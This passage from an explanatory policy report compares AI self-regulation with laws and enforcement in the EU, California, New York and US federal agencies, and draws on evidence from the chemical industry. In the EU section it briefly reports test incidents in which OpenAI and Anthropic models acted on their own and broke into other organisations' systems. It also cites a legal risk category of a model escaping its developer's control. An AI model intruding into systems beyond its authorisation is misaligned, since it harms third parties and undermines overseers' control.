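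This closely resembles the frontier safety policies that companies promised at Seoul, but a regulator now receives the results. It is also the clearest case of co-regulation in the field, since developers took part in drafting the code and a public authority enforces the law behind it.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai are not on the list. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign, and that its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act".

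Signing the code changes how a company can show that it has met its legal duties, but not the duties themselves. A signatory can point to its compliance with the code, which the Commission says reduces paperwork and increases legal certainty. Meta, which didn't sign, has to make its own case that its tests and safeguards are adequate. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. This gives companies a financial reason to sign, but the public would be worse off if less scrutiny meant that nobody checked whether signatories followed the code.

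Signatories still make most of the difficult decisions. They choose the tests, judge how much remaining risk is acceptable and select the safeguards. If a company accepts a filter that misses 5 percent of attacks, the code sets no maximum miss rate to rule that out. The Commission can dispute the decision, but it would need its own evidence.

### What the Commission can do

The heavier duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). It can now demand information, examine a model, require a company to reduce risks, and restrict or recall the model. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).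 A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also fine a developer solely for refusing to answer a request for information.

The European Commission can get much deeper access than most outside assessors. Its procedural rules, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), allow it to request the model weights, the source code, the servers that host the model, and every level of access that the company's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would show what the examiners are doing. Apollo Research and Transluce, by contrast, work at OpenAI on terms the company agreed to, and OpenAI decides whether to grant them more access.

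The same rules partly answer the complaint that the 2026 accord never defined an independent assessor. Before appointing an outside expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and what contracts the expert has had with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert, but a firm that had just designed a company's filters would have trouble qualifying as independent.

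Before it can fine a company, the Commission has to open proceedings, send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, it can order a developer to keep a model off the market before proceedings start. A developer about to release a model that gives reliable help with biological weapons could face such an order.

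So far the European Commission has preferred persuasion. In *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers when the talks are not enough. Talks could fix problems faster than a legal case, but outsiders cannot see what the companies have agreed to change. Staffing may also limit what the Commission does. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

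The first test of these powers concerns models that acted on their own. In October the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about incidents that summer in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened proceedings and was still assessing the companies' replies.

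The Act exempts research, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk. The dispute also matters for misuse, because a thief who steals a model before release gets the same dangerous abilities as one who steals it afterwards. A broad exemption would leave the Commission with little to enforce until the model was on sale.

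### California's duty to follow one's own policy

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has applied since 1 January 2026. The state's governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounted. The new law is based on the safety policies that companies already publish, which it calls frontier AI frameworks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework.

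The words "comply with" let the state enforce a company's own policy. If a developer's framework says that outside experts will test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, and the company skips the test to meet a launch date, the attorney general can now sue for up to $1 million. In 2024, the company would have broken a promise and perhaps suffered some bad publicity.

A framework has to explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including its danger thresholds, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of unreleased weights. It must also describe how the company reviews its safeguards before deciding to release a model. This requirement addresses the fault that the Future of Life Institute found at xAI, which had no procedure linking its thresholds to release decisions. But the law doesn't specify where a threshold should lie or how good a safeguard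 should be. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by explaining that it uses them only occasionally.

Companies can also change their frameworks, but they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days of a significant change. A company that had promised to pause at a certain level of danger could therefore legally drop the promise, as long as it publicly explained why. It has an incentive to do so, because a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. A company that tests for 150 hours risks a penalty if its framework says "we will test for 200 hours", but not if it says "we will test as appropriate".

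The law limits vagueness in a few ways. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. This fixes the problem of safety reports appearing weeks after launch. Developers must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, although the law excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. If a company redacts a document, it must describe what it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

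Employees who assess or manage the most serious risks are protected from retaliation if they report a substantial danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns and tell them each month what the company has done in response. These rules could help people like the two OpenAI employees who warned executives about weak monitoring. Contractors are not covered, because legislators removed them from the bill.

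#### Which misuse counts

The Californian framework only has to cover catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. Most fraud falls far below this scale, and fabricated sexual images don't fit any of these categories.

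Under the condition about human oversight, a hacker who names a hospital as the target and leaves the agent to do the rest might create a catastrophic risk if the damage is large enough, but one who guides the agent through every step would not, even if he caused the same damage.

The definition is stricter about marginal risk than some companies' own policies. A developer can disregard information from its model only if the public could get it in a similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so it can't excuse its model's advice on nerve agents by showing that a rival's model gives the same advice.

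The rules on reporting are much looser. A developer has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to warn a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the theft of model weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury, so a company whose model was stolen would not have to report the theft under this law until someone got hurt. An analysis for the California Legislature shows that legislators narrowed several types of incident to those that cause actual harm.

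They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. That is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large. For one with $20 billion in revenue, it is 0.005 percent, so the embarrassment of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the money. Smaller developers of frontier models must also publish basic information and report incidents, but the penalty clause names only large ones. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, so a victim of misuse can't use the law to recover losses.

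### New York's version

The governor signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White. The revised law copies California's definitions and most of its duties, sometimes word for word. It also requires large developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. It differs from the Californian law mainly in how the state will supervise companies.

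Developers will have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the company concludes that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe it has. After a biological attack, a report 12 days sooner could help many more people get medicine in time. The definition of an incident is just as narrow, however, so developers still won't have to report a theft of model weights that hurts nobody.

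The law also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a statement with this office and paid a share of the office's costs. The statement covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous. A company that doesn't file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day.

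The office's power to make rules may prove more important. It can consider extra reporting requirements, such as what companies should disclose after an incident, without waiting for the legislature. California's law creates no equivalent body, although it requires a state department to recommend updated definitions every year.

For other violations, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the original law allowed $10 million and $30 million. Companies still choose their own thresholds and safeguards, but New York law requires them to describe these "in detail", which gives the attorney general a better argument against a vague framework.

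Federal law could override both states' laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered White House advisers to work with Congress on a national AI law that would replace state ones, according to Morrison Foerster (2025). The order did not repeal any state law. Under its own terms, however, California's act does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

### The FTC's inquiries

The FTC does not need an AI law to act against a company that breaks a promise. A long-standing statute bans unfair or deceptive business practices, and a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them. A company that advertised that an independent auditor had checked its safeguards when none had would risk FTC action, whether or not it had signed the 2026 accord.

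In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission began the investigation that summer and reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could be expensive and change how it designs its models.

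These are demands for evidence, not findings that anyone broke the law. They matter for misuse mainly because they cover safeguards. The academics who scored the White House commitments could use only what companies had published, whereas the FTC can compare a public claim with the internal test results behind it. If a company had told customers that its model reliably refuses to help hackers while its own red team was getting past those refusals every day, the FTC might uncover the discrepancy through the subpoena.

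The FTC can prove a specific promise deceptive much more easily than a vague one. A company's claim that it tests every major model is either true or false, but almost any effort satisfies a promise to "work toward" sharing information. The commission would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which would be hard for a commitment such as an insider-threat programme because few people choose a chatbot on that basis.

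Even if a company has promised nothing, the FTC can argue that its weak safeguards are unfair. It has to show that they cause or are likely to cause substantial harm that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and that the benefits don't outweigh the harm. This could cover someone who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice, but the company would reply that a criminal caused the loss. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive or unfair act under this statute. Instead, it gets an order that sets rules for the company's conduct, often for 20 years, and can seek fines if the company breaks them. A settlement might therefore bind a company to safeguards that no legislature has required.

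### An order and an export ban

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI, prompted largely by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models. The order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could review leading models before release, and it disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security pointed out that the order could not lawfully have created such a requirement anyway, because it cited no statute that allows one.

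Export law lets the government restrict who gets certain technology. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and to Fable 5, the public version of the same model. Brennan Center (2026) described the controls as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, while the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* emphasised that the public lost access altogether. Both can be true, because a company with millions of users may be unable to tell quickly which of them are foreign and may have to block everyone.

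The models were available again on 1 July, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). The controls had lasted 19 days. This was the most direct action taken under any of the powers discussed here against a model that might help attackers, and it did not depend on Anthropic having broken a promise or a published safety rule. Without a published standard, other companies can't tell how dangerous a model has to be before the government withdraws it, or which safeguards would prevent a withdrawal.

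OpenAI's next release showed how much influence the government had gained. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. It had shared the partners' names with the government. OpenAI's agreement was formally voluntary, but the company had just seen what could happen to a competitor. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributed the limited launch to pressure from the administration. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

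Government officials seem to have influenced which companies got this early access, and the public had no criteria for judging the choice. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted by PYMNTS).

### Tests under secret rules

Officials finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that it covers tests of whether models can carry out cyberattacks. The White House presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies on 4 August but did not publish it.

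Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people who were briefed on it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it applies to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either condition. A developer can give the government such a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the final product. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment that logs all access, and even the company's staff may have only limited use of it. The June order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify and allows the government to classify the tests used to decide this.

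There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers who knew the exact hacking tasks could train a model to fail them, and attackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. But this doesn't explain why the public can't know who reviews the models, how a company can challenge a decision or who counts as a "trusted partner" with early access. Allen (2026) explained in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has sued to enforce its request for information about the framework. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release any details.

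Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, argues that the order, the export controls and the framework together amount to licensing in practice, even though no single step does. He repeated this in an October article for Lawfare. Among critics on the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also called the order a de facto "involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" in June, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute used similar words about the framework.

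Conner is right that companies now have a strong reason to ask the government before they release a model. But the public evidence that the government has controlled a release comes mainly from two companies over about four weeks. A normal licensing system has written criteria, a formal decision and a route of appeal. This arrangement seems to lack all three, which makes it easier for the government to use unfairly. Conner notes that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic when it imposed the controls, though he accepts that another administration might have done the same.

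Formally, developers still decide whether to submit a model, what to fix after the tests and when to release it. How free they are in practice depends on whether the government would use export controls again. The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models, including those from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

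## The arguments over whether self-regulation can suffice

Even where law now backs the commitments, developers still choose most of their own tests, thresholds and safeguards. People disagree about whether governments should allow this. The dispute is partly about who knows enough to write good rules, and partly about whether a company can be careful without falling behind competitors that aren't.

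### The case for leaving it to developers

A developer knows things about its model that nobody else does, such as what went into the training data, which requests get past the filters and what its banned customers were trying to do, and few officials have built such a system. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) argues that relying too much on self-regulation leaves companies unaccountable to the public, but accepts that legislatures and regulators lack the specialised knowledge to turn public demands into legal requirements. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* quotes and criticises Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, who said he "would much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries".

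Promises are also quicker to make and change than laws. The Center for Data Innovation's *Starting with Private Sector Commitments* (2023) welcomed the White House commitments partly for this reason. The White House secured commitments from the first seven companies less than three months after the president met industry leaders. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026.

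A law can also keep developers using a method after a better one appears. Industry groups told a US government inquiry that official technical standards would quickly become outdated, according to IAPP's *Spilling the tea on AI accountability*. If a law in early 2025 had required separate filters for requests and answers, Anthropic would have needed an amendment before it could replace them with the cheaper, more resistant system it developed within a year. But this objection applies to laws that prescribe methods. A law could instead require developers to show that their safeguards work, and leave the design to their engineers.

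Compliance also costs small companies proportionally more. If lawyers, audits and paperwork cost $2 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.01 percent of it on compliance, while a company with $10 million spends 20 percent. Legislators can largely avoid this by exempting small companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that American bills often apply only above a high threshold of training computation, cost or revenue, whereas the EU sets a lower threshold and can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk.

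The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, is sympathetic to self-regulation but doesn't treat it as a complete answer. In its October 2026 analysis of the White House accord, Londono welcomed the document but added that other questions remained unanswered. Four days earlier, he had argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (2026) that a federal law could benefit both consumers and industry if it replaced the states' differing rules, which he considered costly and confusing.

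Frazier (2026), in *A Constitutional Yellow Light on a FINRA for AI*, would allow new rules only where a clear market failure affects AI adoption and research, or where legal uncertainty holds back important development. FINRA is the private body that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Frazier's test leaves out cases where a company profits from a product while third parties bear the harm, which is the market failure that matters most for misuse.

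### Rules for models or rules for uses

In 2023, Italy, France and Germany wanted binding law to cover applications of AI and leave foundation models to self-regulation, because they thought the risk lay in how people use the technology. The same model can write letters for a bank or for a fraudster. A law against fraud applies whatever tool the fraudster uses, and it doesn't need rewriting whenever the tool improves.

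The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act*, written in response, compares this reasoning to the slogan that guns don't kill people. It argues that limits on how companies develop and distribute a technology can reduce the damage it does even when people misuse it. It adds that some precautions, including control of the training data and tests of the model's security, cannot be put in place "at the system level alone".

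This argument is convincing for many of the safeguards against misuse. A company that builds a customer service chatbot on someone else's model can restrict the topics and monitor its own users. But it cannot remove virology from the training data, teach the underlying model to refuse, or protect the weights from theft, and it cannot see an attacker who opens an account directly with the developer. Rules about uses also depend on users obeying them, which someone already committing a crime by hacking into a hospital is unlikely to do.

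Bareis (2023), in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, also objected that the three governments' approach would move compliance and liability costs from the largest AI companies to the thousands of smaller businesses and public agencies that adapt their models. A developer can look for a weakness in its model once, while a thousand customers would each have to look for it separately, with less access. Bareis also wrote that the proposal had no sanctions, which is slightly unfair, since the non-paper allowed for them to be added later.

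A more serious objection to regulating models comes from Koonin, who argues in a paper for the Hoover Institution that governments can regulate the use of AI much more easily than its development, and that people who speak of "regulating AI" in general hide the difference. Development is harder to regulate, he argues, because the necessary knowledge is public, companies can buy the computing power, and no single country can control which abilities exist. He adds that rules on development face problems of verification and self-interest, and that the same abilities have beneficial applications.

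Koonin's argument is strong against a law meant to keep a dangerous ability from existing anywhere. It is weaker against a duty to put filters on a hosted model, because a regulator can inspect a known company's service without controlling the rest of the world. The duty would still provide only some months of protection before an open-weight model had the same ability.

Who a rule should apply to may also depend on the type of misuse. A developer can rarely tell a fraudulent email from an honest one, but a bank can delay a suspicious transfer. A developer can more easily recognise detailed help with a biological weapon, and few honest customers need it.

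### Why good intentions may not be enough

The case against self-regulation rests on commercial incentives and doesn't assume that developers are dishonest. Safeguards cost money to run and turn away some legitimate customers, who may go to a competitor with fewer restrictions. Most victims of fraud or hacking are not the developer's customers, so their losses barely affect its sales. If commercial pressure grows, a company can rewrite its promises, as several have done with their pledges to pause.

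The Center for AI Safety's *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient* warned in 2024 that profit motives can erode safety practices despite the best intentions. It cited Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had concluded from their time on OpenAI's board that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called unilateral restraint "a strategic liability", because a company that slows down while its rival continues loses ground without making the world safer.

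An example shows how this can trap companies that would all prefer to be careful. Suppose two companies, A and B, sell similar models, and each must decide whether to use expensive safeguards. The numbers are invented and could represent hundreds of millions of dollars in profit.

| | B uses safeguards | B skips them |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses safeguards** | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 10 |
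| **A skips them** | A earns 10, B earns 3 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to use safeguards. If both use them, each earns 8, and if neither does, each earns 5. If only one uses them, it earns 3 and the other earns 10. Each developer therefore earns 2 more by skipping safeguards, whatever the other does, so both skip them and earn 5 instead of 8. Promising to use safeguards doesn't change this if breaking the promise has no consequences.

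Now suppose a regulator fines companies that skip safeguards. If it catches a fraction *q* of them and the fine is *F*, skipping carries an expected penalty of *q* × *F*. Using safeguards becomes the better choice for each company, whatever the other does, when

*q* × *F* > 2.

If the regulator fines one offender in four, the fine must exceed 8 to deter companies from skipping safeguards. With a fine of 10, the expected penalty is 2.5, so a company that skips safeguards while its rival uses them can expect 7.5, less than the 8 it would get by using them too. Better detection lowers the fine needed, so if the regulator caught half of the offenders, any fine above 4 would be enough.

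Existing penalties can be too small to deter a company from omitting safeguards. If a company could save $10 million by leaving out one safeguard, a single fine of $1 million, California's maximum for a violation, would not deter it even if the fine were certain. The EU's maximum fine is high enough that it could deter a company even when the fine is unlikely. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, a one-in-four chance of the maximum fine would outweigh any saving below €150 million.

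The example also favors self-regulation, because it assumes that both companies earn more when both use safeguards than when neither does. That assumption is plausible for a disaster that would frighten customers away from the whole industry. It is less plausible for fabricated sexual images, which can ruin victims' lives but may cost developers little. If the companies earned 9 each when neither used safeguards, they would have no common interest in promising to use them, and only the victims would gain from a rule requiring them.

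### Reputation, lawsuits and repeated dealings

A company that skips safeguards may lose customers' trust. If this costs it enough, no regulator needs to fine it. A hospital might well pay more for a careful supplier, although it would need a way to tell which suppliers are careful.

Concern for reputation is a weaker deterrent when the public blames the whole industry. Suppose each company that skips safeguards gains 2 but causes a scandal that brings the industry a loss of 3. If the company responsible bears the entire loss, it ends up worse off by 1. If the two companies share the loss equally, the one responsible loses only 1.5 and comes out 0.5 ahead. Shared blame therefore gives companies a reason to draw up a common code, but it also gives each a reason to leave the work to the others.

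Lawsuits could have the same effect as fines if victims could expect to win enough in damages. But a victim of fraud would have to discover which model the criminal used and persuade a court that the developer was also at fault. The worst misuse could cause damage worth more than everything the developer owns, so even a developer certain to lose in court would pay for only part of the harm.

Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Suppose A and B both use safeguards every year until one stops, after which neither uses them again. Each company values next year's profit at a fraction *d* of this year's. Keeping to the agreement brings 8 every year, which is worth 8/(1 − *d*). Breaking it brings 10 in the first year and 5 in every later year, which is worth 10 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Keeping to it is at least as profitable when *d* is 0.4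 or more.

Most established companies care about next year much more than this minimum requires, so two rivals could in theory hold each other to an agreement without any law. But they would have to notice a breach quickly. If B needs two years to discover that A has weakened its filters, the minimum *d* rises to about 0.63. An agreement is also harder to maintain among many developers, especially if some never joined. And a company that expects the race to be decided soon may care little about future rounds.

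The punishment in this agreement is also odd, because the injured company retaliates by dropping its own safeguards, which exposes more third parties to misuse. OpenAI's 2025 framework included a limited version of this punishment in its exception for cases where competitors were careless.

Companies sometimes behave better than the example predicts. Anthropic paused its releases in 2026 even though no one had fined it. Its leaders may have feared a scandal or new laws, or simply wanted to prevent the harm. But a government that relies on such motives needs every important developer to have them.

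### What happened in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. Five years later, the industry's main American trade association launched Responsible Care, a self-regulation programme that all its members had to adopt. The programme contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check it.

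King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They used public records of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants between 1987 and 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. In the main analysis, members then improved more slowly than non-members.

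The evidence that the programme made members worse is fairly weak. When King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. But they found no benefit with either method. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could have truthfully reported a large reduction while doing no better than non-members. Readers of AI companies' safety reports could similarly give voluntary commitments too much credit if they compare each company only with its own past.

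In a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried harder to separate the programme's effect from differences between companies that joined and those that did not. They examined 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. To estimate how likely a company was to join, they used pressures on its other plants, such as local regulation, that should not directly affect pollution at the plant being studied. They found no average reduction in pollution relative to output, using the number of employees as a proxy for output. In several versions of the analysis, toxic air pollution at members' plants was 7 to 9 percent higher than it would have been had they not joined.

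In 2005 the association made certification by outside auditors mandatory. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 plants before and after the change and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no statistically significant effect on accidents either. These results don't rule out small improvements, but they give reason for concern about the White House accord, which relies on auditors and has no penalties of its own.

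Before certification, the programme had a better record on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied nearly 3,000 plants and found that joining the programme reduced accidents. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and injures its own workers, while much of the harm from pollution falls on the neighbours. If so, self-regulation by AI companies is likely to work better against the theft of their model weights than against the use of their models for fraud.

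The programme may also have helped the industry's image. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, found that one company's accident did more harm to others in the industry after a major crisis, and less after the industry formed its self-regulatory body. This gives companies a good reason to join such a scheme, but the reason would be just as good if the scheme improved only their reputation. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent since 2017, but without a comparison with non-members, this figure does not show what the programme contributed.

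Nuclear power is the usual example of successful self-regulation. King and Lenox cite research that credits the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, with greatly reducing the risk of accidents at American plants. The industry had few companies and little price competition, and the institute had the backing of a government regulator. In two cases the institute showed its assessment to the regulator, and one of those cases ended with an order to shut down. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can find out what a company does and have no stake in excusing it.

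AI, like nuclear power, has few leading companies, but AI companies compete much harder with each other. AI also has no equivalent of the public emissions records that American law requires chemical plants to file. Those records were needed to show that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, were doing no better than other chemical companies. AI companies publish some counts of banned accounts, but outsiders cannot calculate how much misuse each model enables.

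### Private expertise and public penalties

Several proposals try to keep the developers' expertise while adding a body that can punish them. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) argues that the accord will need binding enforcement or federal oversight. CEPA's *A high voltage vision to regulate AI* argues for a self-regulatory model over a new state agency with power to set standards, partly because Congress would be more likely to accept it.

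Hadfield and Clark propose "regulatory markets", in which governments would require AI companies to buy oversight from private regulators. These regulators would compete to find better ways to oversee the companies, which could bring in specialists whom a government can't afford to hire. But companies may look for a lenient regulator, and regulators may be lenient to win customers.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes a partial solution to this problem. Developers would publish safety frameworks that meet federal standards, and accredited private verifiers would check them under government supervision. Developers could choose some verifiers, but the government would also assign audits and, in the final phase, appoint one verifier for each type of risk.

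A legislature could also make private oversight optional and protect developers who accept it from lawsuits over their users' misuse. The protection would attract developers, but it would remove one of the few existing pressures on them to pay for safeguards. This would make sense only if the overseers' standards prevented more misuse than the threat of lawsuits did.

### When companies ask for laws

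In 2026 some of the largest companies said promises were no longer enough. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) called for "more than voluntary commitments". It proposed that Congress require tests for severe risks, annual independent audits, protection for unreleased weights and "enforceable consequences" for companies that failed to comply. Under the proposal, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would eventually test the most capable models before release.

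Under OpenAI's plan, the centre could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release without penalty. A developer that ignored the centre's advice would have to publish the findings and explain its response. This would give outsiders much better information than they have now, but would leave the most important decision, whether to release, with the developer.

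Microsoft went further in December, calling for legislation to give governments powers in advance that they could apply in stages, starting with demands for information and testing and moving if necessary to limits on access to computing power. In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside tests and government power to block risky training. Trump's adviser David Sacks called that plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported, meaning a company's attempt to use regulation for its own benefit.

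It is reasonable to suspect large AI companies of favouring rules that benefit them. A large company can afford auditors and lawyers whose fees would ruin a start-up, and it may help write standards that its own products already meet. OpenAI wants federal agencies to stop using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised safety evaluation. That could protect government data, but it would also keep out competitors that had trouble getting an evaluation. OpenAI's plan would also replace state laws on the same risks, so Congress could end up giving the companies weaker rules than some states would have chosen.

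Still, a company can benefit from a law that also protects the public. In the two-company example, a fine that made both use safeguards would raise each one's profit from 5 to 8. Either company could sincerely support that law and still skip safeguards until it passed, because using them alone would cut its profit to 3. Its lobbying would therefore be weak evidence of whether the law was good.

Self-regulation can also favour large companies. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Regulatory gaps and democratic oversight* says that the biggest companies often lead it because they can spend the most on research and advocacy. A start-up has no vote on a standard that five rivals agree among themselves. Under government regulation, it can at least lobby the legislature or challenge the regulator in court.

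The effects of a law depend heavily on which developers it covers. OpenAI says its framework should not lock "today's industry structure into law", and the framework would apply the mandatory tests only to the most capable models. A high threshold would spare most start-ups, but a company just above it might have to pay for the same tests as far richer competitors. Open-weight developers could not follow rules that assumed every developer could monitor its users, so they would need different duties, such as testing a model with its safeguards deliberately removed.

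Even a well-designed law could take effect before people are ready to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's blueprint depends on evaluation methods and a certified group of assessors that do not yet exist, and that it covers years of work in single sentences. If Congress required audits before there were enough qualified auditors, companies might face long delays or buy certificates that meant little. Under Americans for Responsible Innovation's plan, government examiners would do most of the checking at first and private verifiers would take on more of it later, but the examiners would have to come from the same small pool of experts that the companies are hiring from.
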